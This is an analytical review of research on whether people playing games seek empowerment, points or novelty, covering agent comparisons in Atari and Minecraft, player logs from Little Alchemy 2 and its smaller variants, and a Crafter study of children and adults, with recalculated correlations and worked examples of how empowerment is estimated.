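The inactive agent earns no points, controls nothing and sees almost none of the screens that people see. It comes last, or ties for last, on nearly every measure, and one such data point can produce a strong correlation even when the other agents show none. For example, if six agents all have control and similarity values around 5, with no relationship between the two, adding a seventh agent at zero on both will make the correlation high, because all seven points will lie close to a line from zero to the cluster.

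It is possible to recalculate the correlations without the inactive agent from the values in the paper's appendix. Matusch and colleagues don't report the following figures, which use the rounded published values for the six remaining agents in each Atari game. (For Minecraft, the published similarities have only one significant digit, which is too coarse.)

| Correlation with human similarity | Task reward | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
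|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, all seven agents | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| *Breakout*, without the inactive agent | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| *Seaquest*, all seven agents | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| *Seaquest*, without the inactive agent | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.68 | −0.74 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, all seven agents | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*, without the inactive agent | 0.96 | 0.05 | −0.08 | −0.45 |

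Empowerment's correlation falls the most, from an average of 0.64 across the three games to −0.29. It drops to 0.32 in *Breakout* and turns negative in the other two games, where, among agents that do something, those with more control over the next screen tended to be less human-like. The average falls from 0.89 to 0.49 for input entropy and from 0.79 to 0.49 for information gain. Task reward hardly changes, from 0.60 to 0.57, so it would rank first of the four instead of last.

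This new ranking isn't reliable either. With only six agents, a single unusual one can still decide the result. The −0.74 correlation for empowerment in *Seaquest* comes almost entirely from PPO, and removing PPO as well changes it to about −0.04. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, removing the RND-with-reward agent lowers the correlation for task reward from 0.96 to about 0.45. Rounding also adds some error, particularly in *Seaquest*, where the similarities of five of the six agents are within 0.0006 of each other.

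There is a case for keeping the inactive agent, because Matusch and colleagues deliberately included it as one extreme of behaviour, and a good measure of human-like play should rank it last. All the measures do, but this is an easy test because people at play always do something. To show whether people seek control, points or novelty, a measure has to distinguish between active ways of playing, and these data give no sign that realised one-step empowerment can.

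### Other ways to calculate the same quantities

The results also depend on how the researchers defined similarity. As a check, Matusch and colleagues replaced the overlap ratio with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence can account for how much time a player spends on each screen, while the overlap ratio only counts whether the player saw it.

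| Correlation with human similarity | Measured by overlap of screens | Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Input entropy | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Information gain | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.66 |

With this alternative measure of similarity, empowerment clearly beats task reward, because its correlation stays the same while the one for reward drops by more than half. This is the study's best result for empowerment, but the headline figures don't show it. It isn't obvious which measure is better. The time a player spends somewhere seems relevant to what she wants, but it also depends on how quickly she plays and how often she has to start again. The published tables don't contain the values needed to repeat this check without the inactive agent, so the advantage may have the same weakness as the other results.

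Information gain is even more sensitive to its definition. Not all the agents have an explicit model of the game, so the researchers counted which screen followed which and calculated what an ideal observer would have learned from each agent's experience. The headline correlation with human similarity, 0.79, comes from counting repeated transitions only once. Counting every repetition gives −0.36, while using the logarithm or the square root of the counts gives 0.84 in both cases. Three of the four versions agree fairly well, but the outlier is a textbook method and not an obviously wrong choice.

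### The people in the recordings

The human play data come from two public collections. The Atari collection, *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), contains key presses and eye movements recorded during 117 hours of play across 20 games by four amateurs who already knew the games.

Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, but here the game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. If players held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second. They could study a dangerous situation for as long as they liked before moving. After 15 minutes of play, they rested for at least another 15 minutes. Each trial began from the start of the game.

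In 8 of the 20 games, the players matched or beat the world record. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they averaged 38,715 points in 15 minutes, while one of the best learning agents of the time had reached 384. One player per game continued for up to two hours so the researchers could see how far a person could get. In *Breakout*, that player reached the maximum score of 864.

Matusch and colleagues say that it is unclear what the researchers told these players to do. They recognise that this matters, because someone told to score will concentrate on the apparent task, while someone told to enjoy herself may explore. The public record of the dataset, *Atari-HEAD* (2019), lists what the researchers logged for each trial and each frame, including the score, the key and the time the player took to decide, but it includes no instructions to the players.

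There are strong hints that the players were trying to score points. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) used the same set-up with three players in an earlier study, *AGIL*. They write that they wanted the "best possible control policy" from their subjects, and they cite high scores as a merit of the data. The later paper describes the games as "reward-seeking" tasks. None of this shows what the players were told, but people rarely approach a world record without trying to score highly. If the players did play for points, the recordings are poor evidence of what people want when nobody has set them a goal.

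The origin of the Minecraft recordings is clearer. For *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) set up a public Minecraft server. Players picked a task and received in-game money in proportion to the reward they earned. In Treechop, they began in a forest with an iron axe, got one point per unit of wood, and finished when they had 64. Most recordings in the full collection are at expert level, judged by the completion times of people with at least five years of Minecraft experience.

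The Treechop players thus had a named task, an incentive to do it and a set end point. A player who preferred to look for a cave could have done so, but she would have earned nothing for it and could just as easily have chosen a different mode. These recordings are therefore also biased towards task reward, and a close match between reward and human play in Treechop would be weak evidence about play in general.

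The same server also recorded play in Survival mode, where players began with nothing and set their own goals. Guss and colleagues paid them only for their time, to avoid imposing a reward. They suggest that researchers could use these recordings to learn what people pursue in open play. Repeating the comparison with Survival recordings would be a much fairer test of empowerment, though it would need agents that can play Minecraft competently.

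### Agents as data points

The study's 26 data points are agents, not people. The correlations show which measure rises with similarity to humans across agents. They don't show how much control the human players exercised, or whether a person choosing between more control and more points would take the control. Estimating each player's realised empowerment, entropy and score would give more direct evidence, and the Atari recordings contain the key presses needed to do so.

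Such an estimate would be difficult because there is so little recorded human play. Each Atari game has about 250,000 human frames, while each agent has 100 million, 400 times as many. The human set therefore lacks many screens that people could easily have reached. Reaching one of these screens counts against an agent, even though the agent did nothing unusual. Matusch and colleagues list the small human datasets as a limitation and ask for more data, collected with control over what the players are told.

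Four players are also too few to show much about how people differ. In their earlier study, Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained to predict where one player looks was less accurate on another player, with the correlation between predicted and actual gaze falling from 0.478 to 0.387. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which used the later recordings, pooled the players because there was too little data to analyse each one separately. If one of the four liked to explore and another cared only about the score, the pooled screens would mix their styles and would not match how either of them played.

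### Later measures of human-likeness

The data and code of the original comparison are public, but later researchers have mostly measured human-likeness in other ways instead of repeating it. Their results can't confirm or refute the link between empowerment and reward, but they do show that findings about human-likeness depend heavily on what is compared.

Researchers can instead compare where people and agents look. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the Atari recordings to train a model that predicts human gaze. To find what an agent attends to, they blurred one small part of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's internal response changed. They then compared the human and agent attention maps in six games.

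The agents all learned from task reward, and their attention became more like that of human players as they learned. The correlation between the human and artificial attention maps rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 afterwards. Over the course of training, game score had an average correlation of about 0.81 with similarity to human attention, and 0.40 with similarity to a simple map of movement on the screen. These results are consistent with points as an account of human play, but they don't rule out control. The study followed a single kind of agent as it improved, and anything else that improves with practice, including control, would have risen along with the score. It had no agents that sought control or novelty for comparison.

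Guo and colleagues also varied the agents' discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, and with 0.9999 it counts for nearly all of it. The agents' attention was most human-like at 0.9. At 0.9999, the *Breakout* agent attended mainly to the number of lives left and not to the ball. People may still consider the distant future, since they can remember how many lives they have without looking at the counter, and eye tracking doesn't measure what a player keeps in mind.

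The agents in the same study made many more mistakes than the human players and never reached the late stages of the games, so the situations in the two sets of recordings didn't match. Guo's team corrected for this by using their gaze model to predict where a person would look on the screens that the agents did reach. The overlap ratio has no such correction, so it depends on how well an agent plays as well as on what it is trying to do.

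Human judges are another possible standard. *Navigation Turing Test* (2021) introduced an automatic test of whether an agent moves through a game world like a person, and checked the results against human judgments. The test matched those judgments well when it compared human players with the leading agents of the time, but distinguishing finer degrees of human-likeness remained an unsolved problem. The Atari comparison relies on such fine differences. A spectator would be unlikely to notice that one *Seaquest* agent shares 0.37% of its screens with people and another 0.31%.

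More recent studies record the players' circumstances better. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares how people and AI agents learn unfamiliar games. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the researchers paid extra for the highest scores. They used only the best one, three or five players in the comparison. This design suits a study of learning, but it filters out anyone who lost interest in the points. Lidayan and colleagues, by contrast, watched people explore a game whose score they couldn't see.

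## The choices of 29,493 players in Little Alchemy 2

Brändle and colleagues modelled people's choices directly, in a game that gives no points, whereas the Atari and Minecraft comparison ranked artificial agents by how closely their play resembled recordings of people. They found that players favoured elements they could use to make many others. But players also favoured combinations that looked likely to work, and the effect of empowerment was much smaller once the researchers controlled for success.

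### A game without points

In *Little Alchemy 2*, which Jakub Koziol released in 2017, the player starts with four elements: water, fire, earth and air. On each turn she combines two elements. Water and fire make steam, fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup. Whatever she makes stays in her inventory, so she can use it again. The game has 720 elements, including energy, glass, cookie dough and Frankenstein's Monster.

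These elements form 259,560 possible pairs, counting each element paired with itself, but only 3,452 of the pairs (1.3%) make anything. A player who owns 50 elements has 1,275 pairs to choose from. The recipes follow the everyday meanings of the words, so she doesn't have to guess at random.

Koziol helped the researchers collect logs from 1 to 21 June 2019. They kept only players who had started within those three weeks and excluded repeated attempts at the same combination, leaving 4,691,033 attempts. The average player tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements, so roughly three in ten attempts produced something new. But 563 players tried more than 1,000 combinations, 16 tried more than 10,000, and nine found all 720 elements. Fewer than 2% of the players therefore made at least 15% of the choices. The statistical model allows for differences between players, but the most active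 ones still supply a large share of the data.

Little Alchemy 2 has no score, so task reward can't be measured directly. The nearest substitute is success, meaning that an attempt produces a new element. Brändle and colleagues call success an external reward signal, but they also stress that players receive no external rewards. The Little Alchemy Wiki's *Elements* page lists one small reward for collecting, the element "time", which has no recipe and appears when a player owns 100 elements. About 11% of the players in the logs passed that total.

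A player who fits the success-only model cares only whether her next attempt yields something new. Suppose she has clay, space and life, and knows that clay and life make "human" while space and life make "alien". If she has made neither, she has no reason to prefer one, since each would add one element to her inventory. A player who wants empowerment would make the human, because it leads to 83 elements, including hacker, love and ninja, while alien leads only to UFO.

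This measure counts only what an element can make in one further combination. An element that led only to life would have a value of 1, even though life leads to human.

### From word meanings to empowerment values

New players don't know the recipes, so the researchers needed to estimate what a player would guess. Asking people about every pair wasn't feasible. They used neural networks instead, in four steps:

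1. They turned each element's name into a list of 300 numbers with fastText, a language tool that had learned from Wikipedia articles. Words with related meanings get similar numbers. Two such lists, joined end to end, represent a combination.
2. One network used these numbers to estimate the probability that the combination makes anything.
3. Another network estimated how likely each of the 720 elements was to be the result.
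4. The researchers combined the two estimates into an empowerment value for the combination of A and B:

value(A, B) = P(success) × Σ P(result = r) × E(r).

E(r) is the number of different elements that r can make, counting only combinations that the first network gives at least a 50% chance of success.

The empowerment model and the success-only model can favor different choices. Suppose the networks predict a 60% chance that clay and life make something, and that any result is equally likely to be human, with 83 products, or an element with five. The pair's value is 0.6 × (0.5 × 83 + 0.5 × 5) = 26.4. Another pair has a 95% chance of making an element with ten products, so its value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. A player seeking empowerment should try clay and life, while one who wants only to succeed should try the other pair.

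Both networks learned from the game's own recipes, which no new player has seen. To limit this advantage, the researchers used only predictions for combinations they had left out of training. The resulting values still correlate strongly with those from the true recipes (0.83), but according to the researchers' validation experiments, they also match what people expect. Koziol wrote all the recipes, so without that check the model might have captured only Koziol's associations. The model also leaves out learning, whereas a real player's expectations would change as she found out what worked.

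The main rival to empowerment in the study is uncertainty, a preference for elements that the player has seldom used. For an element that she has used t times in T attempts, its value is

U = √(log T ÷ (t + 1)).

After 100 attempts, an element a player has never used has a value of about 2.15, and one she has used nine times has a value of about 0.68. A combination's value is the sum of its two elements' values. This is a crude measure of curiosity because it depends on how often she has used an element, not on how much she could learn from it.

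### What players chose

For each combination a player tried, the researchers randomly drew another that she could have made from the same inventory. They then used logistic regression to estimate how well the difference in value between the two predicted which one she chose. A positive coefficient means that players favoured combinations with higher values, and zero means that the value made no difference.

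The best-fitting model included both motives, with a coefficient of 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for uncertainty. The coefficients are comparable only if both values are on a common scale. If one unit is one standard deviation, players chose a combination over the random alternative about 59% of the time when it was one unit higher in empowerment, and about 55% of the time when it was one unit higher in uncertainty. With millions of choices, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so the size of a coefficient is more informative here than its significance.

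The strongest predictor of players' choices was recency, with a coefficient of 1.76. Players tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because elements stay in the play area after a failed attempt and are easy to try again. In a later experiment without a play area, the recency effect was smaller but still large, at 0.68. Much of what players do therefore seems to come from habit or convenience. The empowerment effect remained, at 0.40, when the researchers added recency to the original model.

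The evidence against curiosity is weaker than it appears from the two main coefficients. The researchers tested their analysis on simulated players with known strategies, and it couldn't fully distinguish uncertainty-guided play from random play. They also acknowledge that they didn't test more elaborate forms of curiosity, such as choosing the combinations that teach a player the most about how the game works.

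The coefficient of 0.38 is also hard to interpret because the empowerment value includes a pair's chance of success. Most possible pairs make nothing, so the random alternative was often hopeless. A player who merely avoided hopeless pairs would therefore appear to seek empowerment.

The same problem affects a simpler finding. Players often used a new element immediately after making it, and they were more likely to do so if it could make many others. The coefficient for this was 0.47, compared with 0.04 for simulated random play, so players considered more than whether an element was new. But an element that can make 83 others offers many chances of success, so someone who cared only about her next attempt would also want to use it right away.

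### Empowerment against success

Brändle and colleagues ran two more analyses to separate the motives. One compared the player's combination with a random alternative matched for success, so that either both worked or both failed. Success therefore couldn't explain the player's choice. For this analysis, they used empowerment values from the game's true recipes.

The other analysis controlled for predicted success. The researchers trained a new network to estimate the empowerment of a combination directly, without multiplying by the chance of success. They then put this estimate into the same regression as the original network's prediction of success. Empowerment had a positive effect in both analyses:

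| Analysis | Empowerment coefficient | With uncertainty added | With recency added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success matched | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Predicted success controlled | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The matched analysis rules out the possibility that empowerment predicts choices only because empowering combinations are ones that work. Two failed combinations both have an empowerment of zero, so the analysis draws only on pairs like human and alien, where both combinations work.

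But players choose combinations they expect to work, and some working combinations are more obvious than others. Suppose clay and life seem a more natural pair than space and life. A player who wanted only to succeed would try clay and life first, and she would look as if she had wanted the 83 further elements. If obvious recipes tend to make useful elements, the coefficient could be positive even when players only want to succeed.

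The analysis with predicted success answers this objection only as far as the network's predictions match the player's own, and they can't match perfectly. For example, people may expect a familiar item such as a human to combine with almost anything, while the network rates its chances lower. If players' expectations are related to empowerment in ways that the network misses, the empowerment coefficient will include some of the effect of expected success, a problem statisticians call residual confounding.

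Both analyses found an effect, which counts in favour of empowerment because they have different weaknesses. The effect is small, however. On the same assumption about scale as before, coefficients of 0.08 and 0.12 mean that players chose the more empowering combination about 52% or 53% of the time. Since the coefficient fell from 0.38, much of the original effect probably came from players choosing combinations they expected to work. The drop doesn't show exactly how much, because the three analyses calculate empowerment differently.

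Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that the success-only model described play well, and they want to compare it with empowerment in more detail using other tasks. Their main article doesn't give the coefficient for predicted success alongside the 0.12, so readers can't tell from it whether predicted success or empowerment had more influence. Their claims became more cautious before publication. In the abstract of their January 2022 preprint, they mention only the drive to create empowering objects, but in the published abstract they add the attempt to succeed as another driver.

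### When players stop

The logs also record when each player stopped. The researchers calculated how many of a player's two most recent attempts had succeeded and how empowering the resulting elements were on average, then tested whether these numbers predicted that she would keep playing.

Recent empowering finds predicted continued play (coefficient 0.41), while recent success predicted stopping (−0.31). The pattern held when the researchers looked back over from one to five attempts, and when they controlled for the number of attempts and inventory size.

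Brändle and colleagues suggest that success can make players stop because they like to "end on a high" and would rather quit soon after finding an element, even one that leads nowhere, than after a series of failures. This would explain why a player who has just made an alien might close the game, while one who has just made a human keeps playing to see what they can make with it.

The result counts against the simplest version of the success account, in which every new element encourages the player equally. But it doesn't show that players stay because they enjoy having more control. Someone who has just made the human element can expect to make many new elements soon, and might stay for those. The elements players found also weren't randomly assigned. Players who are good at guessing recipes probably make more empowering elements, and they may enjoy the game more regardless.

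Success seems to keep people playing in other games. In *Leveling up fun*, Brändle, Wu and Schulz (2025) studied nearly 1.8 million player votes on levels of a puzzle game, a racing game and *Super Mario Maker*, where players build levels for one another. Players of all three preferred levels of intermediate difficulty. In *Super Mario Maker*, they also liked very easy levels better than slightly harder ones, perhaps because they enjoyed finishing them. To test this, the researchers ran an experiment in which people uncovered numbers on large grids. People engaged more with grids that contained more points.

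These studies measured different things, since a player can enjoy a success and still decide it's a good moment to leave. But together they make it unwise to conclude from the −0.31 that players don't care about success.

### Why a patient collector would also make the human

The success-only model looks just one attempt ahead. Evidence against it is therefore evidence that players look further ahead, and they could do so without caring about control at all. Suppose that a collector wants as many elements as possible and has time for 21 more attempts. She is considering two plans:

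- She makes a human and spends the other 20 attempts combining it with things. If half of them work, she gains 1 + 10 = 11 elements.
- She makes an alien, then a UFO, and spends the other 19 attempts on her older elements. If a fifth of them work, she gains 2 + 3.8, or about 6 elements.

She should choose the first plan, and an observer would see her choose the more empowering element. If she meant to play until she had all 720 elements, the order would matter less, because she would eventually make both. But only nine players made all 720. Nearly everyone else benefited from finding the productive elements early.

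The researchers' simulations support this. Several artificial players each started from the four basic elements and made 200 attempts, in 1,000 separate runs per player. The one that chose by empowerment collected more elements than people did, while those that chose at random or by uncertainty collected fewer. The empowerment player had an unfair advantage because it had access to the true recipes, but its success shows that seeking empowerment is a good way to build a collection.

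A player with a particular goal could also appear to seek empowerment. Brändle and colleagues point out that someone who wants to make a solar cell will take a different path from someone who wants chicken soup. If both paths pass through the element "human", both players will make it, even if neither values options for their own sake. The problem is general because control is useful for almost anything else a person might want.

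A better test would use a player's last attempt. A collector who knew that the game was about to end would have no reason to prefer human to alien, since each would add one element and she would have no time to use it. A player who valued having options might still prefer the human. Another test would use a player who already owns all 83 elements that a human can make. The human would then be worth no more to a collector than any other new element. Brändle and colleagues don't report either test.

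### Tiny Alchemy and Tiny Pixels

Brändle and colleagues also built two smaller games using recipes from *Little Alchemy 1*, each with 345 elements to discover. In *Tiny Alchemy*, the elements have their usual names and pictures. *Tiny Pixels* has the same recipes, but the researchers scrambled the pixels in each picture and replaced the names with nonsense words such as "vode", "froint" and "phrime". Players can still combine any two elements, but they can't tell what the elements represent.

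The researchers recruited 97 people for *Tiny Alchemy* and 98 for *Tiny Pixels* through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs. They paid US$0.10 for each new element, and participants could play for as long as they liked, up to two hours.

| | *Little Alchemy 2* | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 29,493 | 97 | 98 |
| Payment for a new element | None | US$0.10 | US$0.10 |
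| Average number of attempts | 158 | 466 | 159 |
| Average number of elements | 51 | 89 | 28 |
| Effect of empowerment on choice | 0.38 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Effect of uncertainty on choice | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Effect of an element's empowerment on its immediate use | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Effect of recent empowerment on continuing | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.27 (not significant) |
| Effect of recent success on continuing | −0.31 | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.52 (not significant) |

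*Tiny Alchemy* largely reproduced the results from the original game. Players again favoured empowering combinations, used empowering elements sooner, and kept playing after finding them. The tendency to stop after a success was not significant, so that earlier finding is less certain.

In *Tiny Pixels*, the positive effect of empowerment disappeared, which the researchers describe as no evidence for empowerment. The coefficient of −0.05 is significantly below zero (p = 0.007), but it is too small to suggest that players avoided empowering elements.

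*Tiny Alchemy* and *Tiny Pixels* share their recipes, so if the empowerment effect in *Tiny Alchemy* were a by-product of how the recipes fit together, it should have appeared in *Tiny Pixels* as well. It did not, so the effect depends on players recognising the elements.

The comparison can't separate empowerment from success, however. A player who can't tell water from fire can't predict which combinations will work or which will give her more options later, so her choices should become less purposeful whether she wants empowerment or success. The effect could also have disappeared in *Tiny Pixels* because people didn't know how to get control, even if they still wanted it.

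An independent experiment supports the idea that meaning matters this much. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested 1,243 people on a different combining task, in which a player might make a stone axe from simpler items. Some saw pictures of real objects, such as a stone or a branch, and others saw abstract symbols. Those with the symbols explored only superficially and did no better than chance, even when they could learn from other players. The experiment did not test whether people at play seek control. Its result explains why *Tiny Pixels* was so hard, but is consistent with either motive.

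### Ten cents per element

Both small games are poor evidence about play for its own sake because players were paid for each new element, which made success the task reward. The average player earned close to $9 in *Tiny Alchemy* and less than $3 in *Tiny Pixels*.

A patient collector who wanted only the money should favour empowering elements, because they lead to more payments. The *Tiny Alchemy* players did favour them. Brändle and colleagues note that these paid players behaved much like the unpaid players of the original game, which they regard as the evidence for intrinsic motivation. But the similarity could equally mean that both groups were collecting elements, the paid players for money and the unpaid players for fun.

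It is also hard to say whether payment changed how people played. The paid players made nearly three times as many attempts in *Tiny Alchemy* as the average player of the original, but their recipes, screen layout and reason for playing also differed. There was no unpaid version of *Tiny Pixels*. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest removing the meanings from the online game, where players are unpaid.

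### Later studies of the same game

No independent team appears to have collected data from new players to repeat the comparison between empowerment and success. A reanalysis should at least be possible, because the data from the two small games are public and the researchers may share the original logs on request.

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, reused the logs of the 29,493 players as a human benchmark for language models. They predicted players' choices of single elements rather than pairs, and they raised an element's empowerment value after a success and lowered it after a failure. They concluded that people balance empowerment and uncertainty, which agrees with the original result. But the study used the same players and started from the same network's values, so it isn't a replication. Adjusting the values this way also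 makes empowerment harder to separate from success, because an element's value depends partly on how often it has worked.

Other researchers have overstated the finding. Lidayan and colleagues write that adults in the alchemy game tried to maximise empowerment. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, use the empowerment model for their simulated players because, they say, it best predicts human choices in the game. In the original study, however, the best model combined empowerment with uncertainty, and a model based on success alone also did well. Colas and colleagues report simulations, so their study adds no evidence about people. They sensibly change the model so that an element has no value if the player already owns it.

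*Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* (Brändle, Kessler and colleagues, 2024) compared how children and adults played *Little Alchemy*. Children relied less on empowerment than adults did and more on uncertainty, and the difference shrank with age. The researchers ran a follow-up experiment to check whether this was because children have different ideas about which things go together, and concluded that the children were using a different strategy. The published abstract gives no sample sizes or coefficients, so the size of the difference is hard to judge. If the result holds up, recognising the elements isn't enough to make someone play for empowerment. Adults may care more about control, or they may only plan further ahead when they collect elements.

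## Children and adults exploring a game with no visible score

Players of *Little Alchemy 2* can only combine elements, while players of Crafter can also explore, fight, build and die. Lidayan and colleagues recorded 26 children and 24 adults playing Crafter with no visible score and no instructions about what to aim for. In the final version of their study, published in *PNAS* in November 2026, they report that players who made more progress also had higher empowerment, and write that empowerment appeared to drive human performance. The correlation is clear enough, but part of it probably comes from how they calculated empowerment, and it doesn't show that the players were seeking control.

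### A score that nobody could see

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter as a simpler and faster relative of Minecraft for testing AI agents. The player sees a small part of a 64-by-64-cell map from above. She has to eat, drink, sleep and defend herself against zombies and skeletons. She can gather materials and make tools, and many of these activities depend on one another. To collect a diamond, she needs an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, and she can't mine stone without a wooden pickaxe. If her health falls to zero, she dies and starts a new "episode" in a different world with an empty inventory.

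Hafner's version gives the player one point for each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone sword, the first time she reaches it in an episode. It also adds 0.1 for each health point she gains and subtracts 0.1 for each one she loses. Lidayan and colleagues showed their players neither the score nor the list of achievements. They also lengthened the daylight, because more monsters appear at night, and removed five of the most advanced actions, which wouldn't fit on a handheld controller.

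The adults came from the University of California, Berkeley, and the children from a museum nearby. The researchers recruited 51 children aged 6 to 12, but the younger ones struggled with the basics, so the analysis excludes children under 8. A short video explained the buttons. Everyone could then play for up to 20 minutes and stop when they liked. The adults took over 2,700 actions on average and the children over 1,300.

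None of the participants had seen Crafter before, but 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played Minecraft. The researchers found that Minecraft experience made little difference to performance. It could still have affected what people thought they were supposed to do, since Minecraft players expect to chop wood and make a pickaxe without being told to.

Hiding the score removes a serious problem with the Atari and Treechop recordings, in which people were probably playing for points or pay. However, players who don't know there are points can't choose between points and control. Researchers can therefore use the human data to compare empowerment with other intrinsic objectives, but not to test whether people prefer control to points.

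The researchers also measured progress largely by what the hidden score rewards. Four of their five exploration scores count achievements: the average share reached per episode, the share reached at least once overall, and two scores for how broadly and how deeply a player worked through the chain of prerequisites. The fifth is the share of the map the player visited. The average per episode is close to Hafner's task reward, so a correlation between empowerment and achievements is largely a correlation between control and points that the player couldn't see. It supports the idea that progress in a game tends to bring control, but it doesn't show whether players wanted the progress or the control.

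### From button presses to bits

The researchers simplified the game to estimate each player's empowerment. They described each state only by what was in the cell in front of the player, what she carried, and any rise in her health, food, water or energy since the previous moment. They left out movements, so the measure covers only attempts to change something. Then they counted how often each action in each state led to each next state, and looked one step ahead, because most meaningful changes in Crafter happen in one step.

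Suppose a player with an empty inventory faces a patch of grass and tries two actions ten times each:

| Action | Gets a sapling | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Interact | 5 | 5 |
| Make Sword (without any wood) | 0 | 10 |

If she uses both actions equally often, a sapling appears a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about what happens next is 0.81 bits. Knowing the action leaves 0.50 bits of uncertainty on average, so the mutual information is 0.31 bits.

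To find the mixture of actions with the highest mutual information, the researchers used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method that Salge and colleagues describe in their introduction. In this example it works as follows:

1. It starts with an even split between the actions.
2. For each action, it measures in bits how much that action's results differ from the overall results. Here the values are 0.21 for Interact and 0.42 for Make Sword.
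3. It multiplies each action's probability by 2 raised to that value, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The split becomes 46% to 54%.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information stops rising.

The split settles at 40% Interact and 60% Make Sword, which gives this state an empowerment of 0.32 bits. In front of a tree, if Interact always gives wood and Make Sword still does nothing, the two actions have different and reliable results, so the empowerment is 1 bit. Lidayan and colleagues then add up the empowerment of all the states. A player who had experienced only the grass and the tree would have a total of 1.32 bits.

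The researchers assume that an action she has never tried in a state could lead to any next state with equal probability, which they say corresponds to low empowerment. This is true when she has tried nothing there, because all her actions then have the same predicted outcomes. But if she has tried one action and always got the same result, an untried action has different predicted outcomes from that one. The state's empowerment is then 0.32 bits if there are two possible next states, and 0.96 bits if there are a hundred, which is almost as much as in a state where she has two reliable options.

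Estimating control from what people happened to do can also be misleading. Salge and colleagues warn that observed data are enough only if nothing else influences both the action and its result. In Crafter, thirst could influence both. Suppose a player drinks only when her water is low. In her record, drinking will always raise the level, even though it would do nothing when the level is full. The simplified state includes rises in water but not the current level, so she would appear to have more control than she does.

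### Who explored further

Adults scored higher than children on every exploration measure except breadth. Adults with higher achievement-based scores also had higher entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, only entropy and empowerment were consistently related to achievements.

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children know less about which actions are likely to work, so they try many that achieve nothing. This would fit children's information gain, the only intrinsic objective on which they didn't fall behind adults. It would also fit the earlier finding that children rely less on empowerment than adults do in *Little Alchemy*. But the adults took twice as many actions, which alone could raise their total empowerment.

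The result for information gain is less secure than the other two because it appears in only one version of the analysis. In Lidayan and colleagues' 2025 preprint, information gain wasn't correlated with exploration in either group, although the numbers of participants and the definition of information gain were the same in both versions. The researchers tested whether each relationship differed from zero, not whether one objective predicted progress better than another. Three objectives, five scores and two groups allow 30 tests, of which one or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The results for entropy and empowerment are too consistent for chance to be a good explanation.

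Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may matter most early on, when there are many new things to see, and that empowerment becomes a better guide later, when a player has seen most states but can still learn to influence them.

### How much follows from the arithmetic

The researchers say that achievements in Crafter mark every meaningful change the player can control. Achievements and empowerment would therefore probably rise together even if players cared about neither.

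The simplified states strengthen this link, because each state includes the inventory and most achievements add or use up items. A player with a pickaxe is in a different state from one without it, even if both are looking at the same tree. Suppose a player starts with nothing and chops the tree five times, trying one useless action before each chop. She earns 1 bit in each of five states, with zero to four pieces of wood, for a total of 5 bits, although all she knows is that chopping gives wood.

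The total also grows with the number of states, even if the player has little control in each. Salge and colleagues instead define average empowerment, which weights each state by how likely it is. The two measures can rank players in opposite orders. If one player has visited ten states with 1 bit in each and another has visited 40 states with half a bit in each, the totals are 10 and 20 bits. If each player spends equal time in each state, the averages are 1 and 0.5 bits.

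The difference over time may have the same origin. Imagine a player who finds new states at a steady rate, spends equal time in each, and has exactly 1 bit of empowerment everywhere:

| States visited | Entropy | Total empowerment | Average empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| 16 | 4 bits | 16 bits | 1 bit |
| 32 | 5 bits | 32 bits | 1 bit |
| 64 | 6 bits | 64 bits | 1 bit |

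Her entropy rises quickly and then more slowly, because each extra bit requires twice as many states. Her total empowerment rises in a straight line, even though her motives never change and she never gains more control over any one state. The table also reproduces the study's finding that empowerment rises more steeply among players with high entropy. Real players don't divide their time so evenly, but the study found the same difference over time in every group, including agents that weren't seeking control.

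Someone who plays for longer has more time to reach achievements and enter new states, so her overall achievement score and her total empowerment should both rise. In the preprint, players often unlocked achievements quickly in the first 100 seconds or so and then continued at a slower but steady pace. More children than adults stopped early, including some who were progressing fast. The researchers don't report adjusting for how much each person played. The amount of play can't explain everything, because the average achievement score is calculated per episode and should depend less on it.

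Information gain is at a disadvantage here because it is averaged per action, while empowerment is a total. Trying an action in a state for the first time adds 1 bit, the second time 0.58 and the third time 0.42, so three attempts give 2 bits in total but only 0.67 per attempt. More practice therefore lowers average information gain, while more states raise total empowerment. This difference could explain at least some of the contrast between the two objectives among the children.

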